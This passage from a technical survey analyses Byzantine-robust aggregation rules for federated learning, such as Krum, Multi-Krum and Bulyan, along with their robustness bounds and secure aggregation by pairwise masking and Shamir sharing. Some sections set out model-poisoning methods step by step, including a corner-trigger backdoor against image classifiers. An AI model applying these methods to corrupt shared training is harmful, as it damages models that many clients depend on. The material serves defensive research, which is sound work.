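where (√2 + 1)² is about 5.83. This holds for every m up to n − f, including Krum. The proof works for any set of vectors, so honest clients may hold completely different data.

When m is large, a second argument gives a tighter upper bound on κ*. At most f of the m selected updates are Byzantine, so their share of the average is at most f/m. Bounding the honest and Byzantine parts separately gives

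κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)²

The same three steps work for the original n − f − 2 neighbours, which Flower uses. An update and its neighbours then include at least n − 2f − 1 honest updates, and this number replaces n − 2f in the first bound. It is still positive when n = 2f + 2, the case Blanchard and colleagues left open, so the error there is bounded, though it may be large. With 20 clients and f = 9, the limit on κ* is about 64.

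### How much the bounds settle

For n = 100 and f = 10, Bareilles and colleagues' formulas give these limits:

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | no general limit |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

The lower limit on Krum's error comes from an example in which each client sends either 0 or 1. Of 90 honest clients, 49 send 1 and 41 send 0. Ten attackers also send 0, so zeros outnumber ones 51 to 49 and Krum returns 0. The honest average is 0.54, so the squared error is 1.20 times the honest variance.

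Suppose 80 honest clients send 0 and ten send −1. The attackers send a number just below 1, which gives them a slightly better score than the honest clients at −1. Multi-Krum therefore keeps the zeros and the attackers' values and discards the ten honest values of −1. The honest average is −0.11 but the output is 0.11, so the squared error is about 0.5 times the variance of the honest values.

The ranges for the two rules overlap, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum. They also do not show how Multi-Krum behaves when attackers are rare. With m = n − f, the lower limit of its range, 4f/(n − 2f), tends to 0 as f/n tends to 0, but the upper limit tends to 1.

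The upper limit is too high in that range. With f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is the plain average and makes no error, yet the formula still gives 1. The limit is too high because the proof allows the selected honest updates to all deviate from the honest average in the same direction. But the deviations of all the honest updates add up to zero, so those of the selected ones must cancel against those of the discarded ones, and with m = n − f at most f honest updates are discarded.

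Bareilles and colleagues do not use this cancellation. Adding it, and otherwise keeping their steps, gives for m = n − f

κ* ≤ f/(n − f) · (1 + (√(2(n − f)) + √f) / √(n − 2f))²

For n = 100 and f = 10, the new upper limit is about 0.90, down from 2.62 and below Krum's minimum of 1.20. Multi-Krum with m = 90 is therefore more robust than Krum in the worst case, as practitioners had concluded from experiments. When attackers are rare, the new upper limit falls to zero in proportion to f/n, as the lower limit does.

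### What the coefficient means for training

A bound on κ* also improves the 2017 condition. If honest updates are independent draws with mean g, their average also has mean g, and the expected output is at most √κ* · √d · σ from g. The factor √κ* replaces η. For n = 100 and f = 10, η is 20.8, while √κ* is at most 2.56 for Krum and 1.62 for Multi-Krum, even with the published limits. In the easier case above, Multi-Krum needs three examples per update, while Krum's original proof required 431.

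When f is a fixed share of the clients, η grows in proportion to n, and Blanchard and colleagues had asked whether it could be smaller. The limits on κ* depend only on that share. The proof of these limits also avoids a weak step in the 2017 proof, which assumes that the honest neighbours of the selected update average to g. That step is weak because the updates' values determine which ones count as neighbours, and attackers can influence the selection.

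When clients hold different data, an error remains even without sampling noise. Allouah and colleagues analyse training in which every honest client computes its gradient on all its data. They write G² for the largest variance these gradients can have across clients. After T rounds, the squared length of the honest gradient at the chosen model is at most

4κG² + C/T

where C depends on the starting model and the smoothness of the loss. More rounds remove the second term but not the first. With κ = 2.62 the floor is at most 10.5 · G², and with κ = 6.56 it is at most 26.2 · G². No algorithm can avoid a floor of the order of (f/n) · G², because some honest clients with unusual data look exactly like attackers.

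Allouah and colleagues therefore count a rule as optimal if its κ is of the order of f/n. Krum does not qualify, because its κ stays near 1 or above however few attackers there are. By the cancellation argument, Multi-Krum with m = n − f is optimal as long as f is well below n/2.

If all clients draw from the same data, G is zero and the only remaining obstacle is sampling noise. Farhadkhani and colleagues reduce this noise by having each client send its momentum, a running average of its gradients that it updates as β times the old average plus (1 − β) times the new gradient. With β close to 1, noise averages out over many rounds and the honest vectors move closer together, which limits the harm attackers can do. They prove that the expected squared gradient then falls in proportion to 1/√T, so training is no longer confined to the basin of the 2017 theorem. In their MNIST tests with seven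 attackers among 15 clients, momentum with β = 0.999 improved the accuracy of Multi-Krum* with m = n − f.

### When f is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the server sets f to at least the true number of attackers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) calls the server's setting f̂ and the true number f. It proves that if f̂ is below f, a rule that is robust to f̂ attackers may have an unbounded error, and training may diverge. Its example is the trimmed mean, which drops the f̂ highest and f̂ lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.

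Multi-Krum can fail in the same way. If m = n − f̂, there are fewer than m honest updates, so the selection must include at least f − f̂ updates from attackers, however far they are from the honest ones.

This can also happen with a small m. Flower's defaults are f̂ = 0 and m = 1. Suppose 97 honest clients send updates near 0, two attackers send a remote number R, and a third sends R/100. Each score includes the 98 nearest neighbours, so an honest client's score must include one of the updates at R and is about 1.000 · R². The third attacker's update is slightly closer to R, so its score is about 0.990 · R². Krum therefore returns R/100, as in the attack on the naive rule from 2017, and the attackers can make R as large as they like.

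Setting f̂ too high is safer but raises the lowest coefficient a rule can achieve. Chen and colleagues prove that any rule robust to f̂ attackers has a coefficient of at least f̂/(n − f − f̂) when only f are present. With 100 clients and ten attackers, this minimum is 0.125 for f̂ = 10 and 0.8 for f̂ = 40. Even with no attackers, it is 0.67 for f̂ = 40. The corresponding lower bound for training is this coefficient times G², so setting f̂ too high does the most harm when clients' data differ most.

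Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 clients, four of which sent random noise. The server used the trimmed mean instead of Multi-Krum, so the results illustrate the trade-off but do not measure Multi-Krum's accuracy.

| Setting f̂ (true f = 4) | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, very different data |
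|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 49.8% |
| 7 | 74.0% | 43.7% |

Setting f̂, the server's estimate of the number of attackers, one too low ruined the model whether clients had similar or very different data. Setting it three too high reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points with similar data and by about 11 with very different data. With no attackers and very different data, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from 65.6% to 43.4%, compared with 10% for random guessing. A server that is unsure how many attackers there are should therefore choose a high f̂, but this can lower accuracy by about a third when honest clients' data differ most.

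### Estimating f from the updates

The server could instead estimate f afresh in every round. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, do this with a rule called ArKrum, which works as follows:

1. For each client, sort the squared distances from its update to all the updates.
2. Discard distances beyond a threshold, which is the median plus the gap between the median and the smallest distance. If the list includes the client's zero distance to itself, the threshold is twice the median.
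3. Look for a jump in the remaining distances by splitting the list in two so that each part is as uniform as possible. The position of the split gives that client's own estimate f̂ᵢ.
4. Add up the n − f̂ᵢ − 2 smallest distances to get the client's score, and find the update with the lowest score.
5. Average the n − f̂ᵢ updates nearest to that one.

The second step corrects a fault in Yang and Imam's earlier rule, rKrum. Extreme updates shifted the split towards them, so attackers with less extreme updates were classed as honest and the estimate was too low.

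Multi-Krum averages the updates with the best scores. In its last step, ArKrum instead averages the neighbours of the single update with the best score, so its result depends on that update being sound. The version of Multi-Krum that Yang and Imam use for comparison also averages the neighbours of a single update.

The ArKrum experiments used handwritten digits and tweets labelled by sentiment, with 100 clients, 48 of them Byzantine. When the attackers sent large outliers or moderate random noise, ArKrum did about as well as the comparison rule, which was given the true f. When the attackers trained on data with swapped labels, every Krum variant failed on both datasets. Plain averaging did better than all of them on the digits when clients held different data.

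Every test used 48 attackers, the maximum for Krum with 100 clients. A server that assumed the maximum would have had the right f every time, so the experiments do not show whether ArKrum recovers the accuracy that a high fixed f̂ loses when there are few attackers. Recovering that accuracy is the main reason to estimate f.

Yang and Imam give no robustness proof, and the 2026 proof does not apply to ArKrum. That proof compares scores that all sum distances to the same number of neighbours, whereas in ArKrum a client with a higher estimate of f sums fewer distances and tends to get a lower score. The attackers also choose some of the distances from which the server computes the estimates. If they can push an estimate below the true f, they break the one condition that all of Multi-Krum's guarantees depend on. For a provable guarantee, the server still needs a limit on the number of attackers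 that is set independently of the updates, for example by checking who may register as a client.

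## Attacks inside the honest spread, and clients with different data

Multi-Krum's error bound limits how far the output can lie from the honest average, but not in which direction. In the seven-client example, two attackers at 10 achieve nothing, while two at 1.25 raise the result from 1.0 to 1.23. If we subtract 1.1 from all seven updates, the distances stay the same, so Multi-Krum selects the same three clients. The honest average is now −0.1 and the output is +0.13, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though the error is the same size.

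This situation is normal late in training, when the true gradient is small compared with the differences between clients. The error can also build up over many rounds, because attackers can push in the same direction every time, while honest noise changes direction each round and largely cancels out.

### What identical attackers gain

Each attacker sends 1.25, and its three nearest neighbours are the other attacker's 1.25, 1.2 and 1.1. Its score is the sum of the squared distances to them, 0 + 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025. If the second attacker sent 10 instead, the first attacker's third neighbour would be 1.0. Its score would rise to 0.0875, and Multi-Krum with m = 3 would leave it out.

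When f attackers send identical updates, only n − 2f − 1 neighbours add to each attacker's score, while all n − f − 2 usually add to an honest client's. If honest updates are all about equally far apart, the attackers' squared distance from them can be (n − f − 2)/(n − 2f − 1) times the squared distance between honest updates before the attackers score worse. With 100 clients, this factor is only 1.11 for f = 10 but 16.7 for f = 48. Several of the experiments below use the largest f that Krum allows, which makes collusion look more powerful than it would be with few attackers.

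### A large change to one parameter

Suppose each of the d coordinates of an honest update varies independently with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ², but the squared distance from an honest update to the honest average is only about dσ². An attacker can send the honest average with γ added to one coordinate. Its squared distance from an honest update is about dσ² + γ², so it is typically no farther away than another honest update as long as γ is at most √d · σ. In a model with a million parameters, the attacker can therefore shift one parameter's entry by 1,000 standard deviations.

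*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) described this margin and showed that attackers who send identical updates can widen it by a further factor of about √f when n = 2f + 3. The attackers don't need to see the honest updates, because they can estimate the average honest update from their own data.

Averaging reduces the attack but does not remove it. With n = 100, f = 10 and m = 90, ten attackers who each add 1,000σ to one coordinate shift Multi-Krum's output in that coordinate by about 111σ. The robustness coefficient κ* permits far more than this, because it compares squared error with honest variance, both summed over all coordinates, and here the error is 1.2% of the variance.

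El Mhamdi and colleagues trained a network of about 80,000 parameters on MNIST with 30 honest clients and 27 attackers. The attack lasted only 50 rounds, but the model trained with Krum had not recovered 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest clients, 18 attackers and an attack that never stopped, Krum's accuracy was down 33% after 1,000 rounds. With nine attackers among 39 clients on MNIST, Krum failed at an initial learning rate of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, where training was much slower.

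Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a check on each coordinate:

1. Run Krum, move the update it returns into a selection set, and repeat on the rest until the set has n − 2f members.
2. For each coordinate, find the median of the selected values.
3. Average the n − 4f values closest to that median, and use the result as that coordinate of the output.

Every value that survives step 3 lies between two honest values, so a single enormous entry cannot get through. El Mhamdi and colleagues put the remaining margin on the order of σ/√d, where σ is the noise of the whole vector. If σ is instead the noise in one coordinate, Bulyan reduces the margin from about √d · σ to about σ. This is an improvement by a factor of √d, although the two figures in their abstract might suggest a factor of d. The proof assumes that the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates.

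Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so 100 clients can tolerate at most 24 attackers instead of Krum's 48. It also averages fewer values, only three per coordinate with 39 clients and f = 9. In that setting, Bulyan under attack matched an average of only the honest updates on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without attackers, it learned more slowly than averaging when batches were small, but the slowdown was slight with at least 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

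### A small change to every parameter

A check on each coordinate does not help if no single coordinate looks unusual. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this principle:

1. The attackers compute ordinary updates on their own data and use them to estimate the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of every coordinate j.
2. They choose a number z small enough that some honest clients probably lie farther out than μⱼ + zσⱼ. For 24 attackers among 50 clients, they need two such honest clients to form a majority, which gives z = 1.75.
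3. They all send μⱼ + zσⱼ in every coordinate.

Krum is an easy target for this attack. Under the same assumption of independent coordinates, the malicious update's squared distance from an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ², while two honest updates are about 2dσ² apart. For any z below 1, the malicious update is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. The attackers can also use a z somewhat above 1, because they all send the same update and the zero distance between their copies lowers their Krum scores.

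The test on CIFAR-10 used 51 clients, about 20% of them malicious, and z = 1. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The attack cut this by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. These must be relative losses, so accuracy with Krum fell to about 20%. When Baruch and colleagues made every client shift its update by one standard deviation, the model reached 20.9%. The similar accuracy suggests that Krum chose a malicious update in almost every round.

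They did not test Multi-Krum, but its weakness here should be much milder. If it selects all ten attackers and averages 41 updates, the attackers have 24% of the weight, compared with 20% in a plain average. Multi-Krum would then do slightly worse than no defence, because it discards some honest updates and keeps all the malicious ones.

Attackers can also hide a backdoor within the spread of honest updates. A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger. With 12 attackers among 51 clients and z = 0.2, the CIFAR-10 model trained with Krum gave the attackers' label to 95.1% of images with a bright square in one corner. Its accuracy on normal images was 52.5%, which might not seem suspicious to an operator training a model for a new task. Under plain averaging, the trigger worked on only 7.3% of images.

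### Reversing the direction of training

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes an attack that makes the inner product of the aggregation rule's output and the true gradient negative. Every attacker sends −ε times the average of the honest updates, where ε is a small positive number. Near a minimum, the honest average is close to zero, so this small negative multiple is too, and it lies among the honest updates.

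Their one-dimensional example has six honest clients, who send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers, who all send −0.1. With f = 3, each client's score is the sum of squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. Each attacker scores 0.0244 and the best honest client scores 0.0304. Krum picks the lowest score, so it returns −0.1, although the honest average is +0.217.

A larger m does not fix this example. With m = 6, Multi-Krum selects the three attackers' updates along with 0, 0.02 and 0.14, and returns −0.023, which moves training backwards. The plain average of all nine updates is +0.111, which has the right sign. Multi-Krum's guarantee still holds, because its squared error is about 1.7 times the honest variance and the proved limit for this case is 9.7 times.

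Xie and colleagues also proved that Krum fails in this way when n = 2f + 3, under conditions that include a minimum number of honest clients. For ε = 1, the proof requires more than 20, but fewer were enough in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, with 14 honest clients and 11 attackers, Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and withstood the attack only at ε = 10. This explains why the 2017 experiments missed the problem. Blanchard and colleagues also reversed the gradient, but they scaled it up so far that Krum could easily reject it.

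### Attacks fitted to the rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can run it privately and search for the most harmful update the rule would still accept. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) did this for Krum in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. One malicious client starts from the current model and moves every parameter by λ in the opposite direction from honest training. The other malicious clients send almost the same vector to support it. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum selects the malicious vector.

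With 20 attackers among 100 clients, this attack raised the error of a neural network on MNIST from 11% to 77%. When the attackers knew only their own clients' data, the error still reached 75%. Flipping the labels in the attackers' training data left the error at 10%, so Krum's success against a generic attack did not show how well it would do against one fitted to it. The trimmed mean held up better, with an error of 23% under the attack fitted to it.

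In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) extended the method to the iterated version of Multi-Krum. Each attacker sends the honest average plus γ times a fixed harmful direction, and the attackers search for the largest γ at which the rule still selects every malicious update. Getting every malicious update selected maximises the attackers' share of the average and displaces honest updates from it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions for each dataset because the best one varied. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Multi-Krum lost when 20% of clients were malicious and knew all the honest updates.

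| Dataset and model | Accuracy without attack | Lost to the attack of Fang and colleagues | Lost to the attack of Baruch and colleagues | Lost to the fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.6% | 12.6 | 20.5 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.4% | 8.5 | 23.6 | 32.5 |
| Purchase, fully connected | 91.9% | 13.7 | 1.5 | 21.4 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 96.1% | 11.5 | 6.1 | 18.6 |
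| FEMNIST, convolutional | 86.6% | 34.5 | 15.7 | 78.8 |

Keeping the aggregation rule secret offers little protection. Another of their attacks limits the malicious update's distance from any honest update to the largest distance between two honest updates. The attackers don't need to know the rule, and they can use updates computed on their own data in place of the honest ones. This reduced accuracy under Multi-Krum by 31.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and by 79.5 on FEMNIST.

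Random selection of clients helps more. When the server picked only 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients for each round, the fitted attack's damage to Multi-Krum with AlexNet fell from 36.8 points to 22.2, because many rounds included few attackers or none. The assumption that 20% of clients are malicious is also demanding for a fleet of phones, since it means 1,300 compromised devices in a round of 6,500, although a consortium of ten hospitals would reach 20% with two malicious members. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the real impact of such attacks on production systems is not fully understood.

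### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Multi-Krum has performed better in recent tests where the attackers only corrupt their training data. In *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, Multi-Krum averaged 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 over a set of data-poisoning attacks, with similar data on every client. Krum averaged 72.6%, Bulyan 72.0%, the coordinate-wise median 75.1% and plain averaging 65.9%. An attacker who trains normally on bad data has much less control over the update than one who writes it directly, so these figures are consistent with the large losses in the table above.

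*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) tested crafted updates where each client adds noise for privacy before it replies. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, attackers needed to control 20% to 25% of the clients to significantly affect a server that used Multi-Krum. The defence was weaker on harder tasks.

Attacks have meanwhile come to rely more on local training. The backdoor attack in *Bypassing Krum* (2026) targets Krum and Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 with three malicious clients per round, which is within the number that Krum assumes. During training, the attackers compare their update with six reference updates built from their own data, which imitate the noise and the differences in data expected among honest clients.

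### Honest clients with unusual data

When honest clients have different data, their updates spread more widely, which gives attackers more room to hide. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr artificially varied how much clients' data differed on MNIST and Purchase, and every attack did more damage as the differences grew. In FEMNIST the differences are real, because each client holds one person's handwriting. There, the fitted attack reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy to 7.8%.

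Differences between clients' data also cause harm when there are no attackers. Suppose seven honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1, and the last two are hospitals with unusual patients. With f = 2 and m = 5, Multi-Krum drops both hospitals and returns 1.0 instead of 1.3, the mean of all seven. Dropping the last two would be correct if they were attackers, but no rule can distinguish the two cases from the updates alone.

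Unlike sampling noise, the difference does not average out over the rounds. The hospitals' updates will probably be the most distant next time as well, so Multi-Krum will drop them again. The model then learns nothing from their patients and continues to do badly on them, especially on those whose data the other clients cannot replace. This keeps the hospitals' gradients large, which makes them look even more like attackers.

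García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, tested Krum and Multi-Krum without attackers on models that had to recognise whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling. When 200 clients held evenly mixed photographs, accuracy was 91.3% with Krum and 91.0% with Multi-Krum at m = 5, which the paper calls Bulyan. When each of 1,800 clients held photographs of only one celebrity, accuracy fell to 72.4% with Krum and 81.0% with Multi-Krum. Some of this drop may be due to noise, since each of the 1,800 clients also had far fewer photographs.

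With very few clients, the outcome can depend on which one Krum picks. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested Krum with five random seeds. In four runs, the prediction error was about 19. In the fifth, Krum selected an honest client whose model fitted poorly, and the error was about 41. Multi-Krum with a larger m would have averaged that client's model with others.

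### Momentum, bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Three widely used remedies make honest vectors more alike before the server compares them, which leaves attackers less room.

In the method of Farhadkhani and colleagues, each client sends a running average of its gradients, called **client momentum**, which reduces the noise over time. If the true gradient changes slowly, the standard deviation of the remaining noise is √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times the original, where β is the weight on the old average. The remaining noise is 23% of the original for β = 0.9 and 7% for β = 0.99. With β = 0.99, an attacker who could previously hide a shift of σ can hide only about 0.07σ.

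Momentum requires a long history from each client, on the order of 100 rounds for β = 0.99. A bank that takes part in every round has that history, unlike a phone that joins only a few. Momentum also does not address heterogeneity, because a hospital's running average settles on its own gradient, which still differs from the other clients' gradients.

**Bucketing** averages over clients instead of rounds:

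1. The server shuffles the n updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates and averages each bucket.
3. It applies Multi-Krum to the n/s bucket averages, with f unchanged.

The variance between honest buckets is about 1/s of the variance between honest clients, whether it comes from noise or from different data. A hospital with unusual data shares its bucket with ordinary ones, so Multi-Krum is less likely to discard its contribution. Attackers who send identical updates also lose part of their advantage, because those in separate buckets are mixed with different honest updates and the distance between their buckets is no longer zero.

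However, one attacker can spoil a whole bucket. With 100 clients, ten attackers and s = 4, up to ten of the 25 buckets are bad, so the malicious share rises from 10% to as much as 40%. With s = 5 it can reach half, which no rule can withstand. The method therefore assumes that attackers are rare and cannot predict the shuffle. In the CIFAR-10 comparison from *SoK*, bucketing averaged only 47.5%, well below plain averaging, but the clients there had similar data, which is where bucketing helps least.

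**Nearest-neighbour mixing**, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps all n vectors:

1. For each update, the server finds the n − f closest updates, including the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the average of that group.
3. It applies Multi-Krum or another rule to the n mixed vectors.

In the example with two attackers at 1.25, each group has five members. The updates 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 become 1.0, and the other four, including both attackers' updates, become 1.16. Multi-Krum with m = 3 then returns 1.16 instead of 1.23, which roughly halves the squared error.

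Mixing needs only a correct f and the distances between all pairs of updates, without any history or random shuffle. Computing the mixed vectors takes up to n²d further operations, roughly doubling the server's work. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing reduces Krum's κ to the order of f/n when f is well below n/2. Multi-Krum with m = n − f already achieves that order, so mixing can improve it less.

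Multi-Krum still excludes the two unusual hospitals after mixing. Their updates, 2.0 and 2.1, both become 1.48, while the other five become 1.0. With m = 5, Multi-Krum selects those five and returns 1.0, as it did before.

### Scoring each layer separately

A neural network's layers differ greatly in size, and the largest dominates the distance between two updates. In one network that García-Márquez and colleagues used, the first fully connected layer has 1.6 million parameters and the first convolutional layer has about 600. Two clients' updates could differ completely in the small layer with almost no effect on their Krum scores.

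Their layerwise variant runs the rule once per layer and joins the results, so different layers of the output may come from different clients. This also limits the attack on a single coordinate. The margin √d is about 24 in the layer with 600 parameters, but it is still about 1,265 in the large layer.

A second change replaces Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two updates. Because cosine distance ignores length, the server first shortens any update longer than the median. The next table shows the accuracy with each change without attackers, averaged over the last ten rounds.

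| Rule and dataset | Original | Layerwise | Cosine with clipping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 87.1% |
| Krum, one celebrity per client | 72.4% | 71.2% | 87.0% | 88.5% |
| Multi-Krum (m = 5), CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Multi-Krum (m = 5), one celebrity per client | 81.0% | 78.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |

Scoring by layer did not improve Multi-Krum. All of the benefit came from the other change, which combined cosine distance with clipping. The experiments do not separate these two, so the benefit may come from either. Clipping is a plausible source because cosine and Euclidean distance would rank neighbours identically if all updates had the same length.

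Splitting the update into layers cannot improve the theoretical guarantee. García-Márquez and colleagues also argue that the layerwise rule has a better one, because Krum's bound grows with √d and each layer has a smaller d. But the bound depends on the ratio of noise to gradient, and each layer contains only part of the gradient. The ratio for the whole update always lies between those of the best and worst layers, and the worst layer determines the layerwise guarantee.

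Their combined method did about as well under attack as it did without attackers. But the attackers trained on random labels and often scaled up the result, so this is weak evidence of how the method would handle updates designed to stay close to the honest ones. A stronger test fits the attack to the new defence. *SpectralKrum* (2025), a Krum variant that compares updates along their main directions of variation, was tested against such an attack and against one that gradually steers those directions over many rounds. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also fitted an attack to their own alternative to Multi-Krum, which removes the updates that stand out most along the direction of greatest variance. That attack lowered accuracy by at most 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet.

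## What secure aggregation hides, and what a sound combination must achieve

Every defence described so far, from Multi-Krum to its layerwise variants, relies on the server reading each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2017) describes the best-known protocol, designed for phones that may lose their connection midway.

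### Masks that cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. One client adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose three clients hold the updates 2, 5 and 9, each with a single entry. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 4, clients 1 and 3 share 7, and clients 2 and 3 share 3.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
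|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | + 4 + 7 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | − 4 + 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | − 7 − 3 | −1 |

The messages add up to 16, just as the updates do, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. But the same messages fit many other sets of updates. For example, clients holding 10, 5 and 1 would also have sent 13, 4 and −1 if their masks had been 1, 2 and 0.

To hide the updates completely, the clients must draw each mask from a fixed range in which every value is equally likely. They use whole numbers from 0 to R − 1 and wrap round at R, as a clock does at 12. With R = 100, client 3 sends 99 instead of −1, and the total of 116 wraps round to 16. For any three updates that add up to 16, exactly R of the R³ possible sets of masks produce these messages, so the server learns only the sum.

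Clients must round their updates to whole numbers before masking them, and R must be larger than any possible sum. For 1,024 clients with 16-bit entries, each masked entry takes 26 bits. With keys and other overhead included, a client with about a million entries transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks.

Multi-Krum does not work on these messages. The updates of clients 1 and 2 are 3 apart, but their messages are 9 apart. With three or more clients, the difference between any two messages is uniformly random, so the server cannot correct this error, and Krum scores computed from the messages would be random too.

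Even if the server knew which clients to select, it could not get the sum of their updates by adding their messages. For clients 1 and 2, it would get 17 instead of 7, because their masks with client 3 would not cancel. The selected clients could run the protocol again among themselves to give the server the correct sum. But if the server also has the total for all three clients, which is 16, it can subtract 7 and obtain client 3's update.

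### Clients that drop out

If an update has 10 million entries, each pair of clients needs a mask with 10 million entries. To avoid sending the masks, each pair agrees on a short seed by Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each client publishes one key and keeps another secret, and either client can compute the seed from its own secret key and the other's public key. The server passes the public keys along but cannot compute the seed from them. Both clients then feed the seed to a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches it into a long list of random-looking numbers, which serves as their mask.

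If client 3 drops out after the exchange, the server holds only 13 and 4, and their total is off by the two masks that client 3 would have cancelled. To prepare for this, each client splits its secret key into pieces and shares them with the other clients. If enough clients remain, they can rebuild client 3's key and use it to recover the masks 7 and 3.

This recovery can expose a client's update. If client 3 was only slow, its −1 may arrive after the server has rebuilt the masks. The server can then compute −1 + 7 + 3 = 9, which is client 3's update. A dishonest server could do this to any client by pretending that it had dropped out.

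Each client therefore adds a private mask as well, generated from a seed of its own, and deposits pieces of this seed too. If client 3's private mask is 6, its message is 5, and removing the pairwise masks gives 15 instead of 9. The full protocol runs as follows:

1. Each client sends its public keys to the server, which passes them on to the others.
2. Each client splits its secret masking key and its private seed into pieces, and sends every other client one encrypted piece of each.
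3. Each client sends its masked update.
4. The server announces whose updates have arrived. The clients sign this list and check that enough others have signed the same one.
5. For every client on the list, the others hand over their pieces of its private seed. For every client that dropped out, they hand over their pieces of its masking key. An honest client never hands over both for the same client.
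6. The server rebuilds these secrets, subtracts the remaining masks, and obtains the sum of the updates on the list.

Dropouts add a lot of computation for the server, because it has to regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with every remaining client. In a test with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries per update, the server's running time rose from about five seconds with no dropouts to almost seven minutes when 30% of the clients dropped out.

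Later, *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) showed how to reduce each client's work and traffic from linear in the number of clients to polylogarithmic, which grows far more slowly. *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly how much randomness and communication a sum requires when up to T clients collude and have unlimited computing power. Neither result gives the server a way to compare updates.

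### Shamir secret sharing

The clients split their keys and seeds by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To share a secret s so that any T pieces reveal nothing and T + 1 recover it, a client draws T random numbers r₁, …, r_T and forms the polynomial

q(x) = s + r₁x + … + r_T x^T

It gives q(1) to client 1, q(2) to client 2, and so on. All the arithmetic wraps round at a prime number p.

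With p = 101, T = 1, a secret of 2 and a random number of 30, the polynomial is the line 2 + 30x, and the pieces at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 32, 62 and 92. A client that holds only the first piece knows that the line passes through 32 at x = 1. Exactly one such line exists for every possible secret, so the piece reveals nothing about the secret. Any two pieces determine the line. From 32 and 62, the slope is 30, so the secret is 32 − 30 = 2.

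T + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree T. A higher T protects against more colluders but requires more clients to stay online to recover the secret.

### What the masking protocol guarantees

Bonawitz and colleagues prove privacy with a simulation argument. A party's view is everything it holds or receives during the protocol. The proof constructs a simulator, a program given only the colluders' own updates and the sum of everyone else's. If its output looks just like the colluders' real view, that view cannot contain anything about the hidden updates beyond their sum.

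For the three masked messages, with R = 100, the simulator receives only the sum, 16. It draws two random numbers from 0 to 99 and chooses the third so that all three add up to 16 modulo 100. The simulated messages have the same distribution as the real ones. In the full protocol, the masks come from seeds, so the match is no longer exact, but no feasible computation can distinguish the simulated messages from the real ones.

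A dishonest server can try to show different lists to different clients in step 4. Some would then hand over pieces of a client's masking key, and others pieces of its private seed. To prevent this, a client continues only if at least t clients have signed its list, where t is also the number of pieces needed to rebuild a secret. Honest clients sign only one list each, but c colluders can sign both, so two lists can get at most n + c signatures in total. They therefore cannot both get t signatures if 2t > n + c. With 100 clients and t = 67, a server colluding with up to 33 clients still learns only a sum that covers at least 34 others.

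This guarantee requires clients to know whose public keys they are using. Otherwise the server could impersonate all of a client's partners, collect every piece of that client's secrets and unmask its update.

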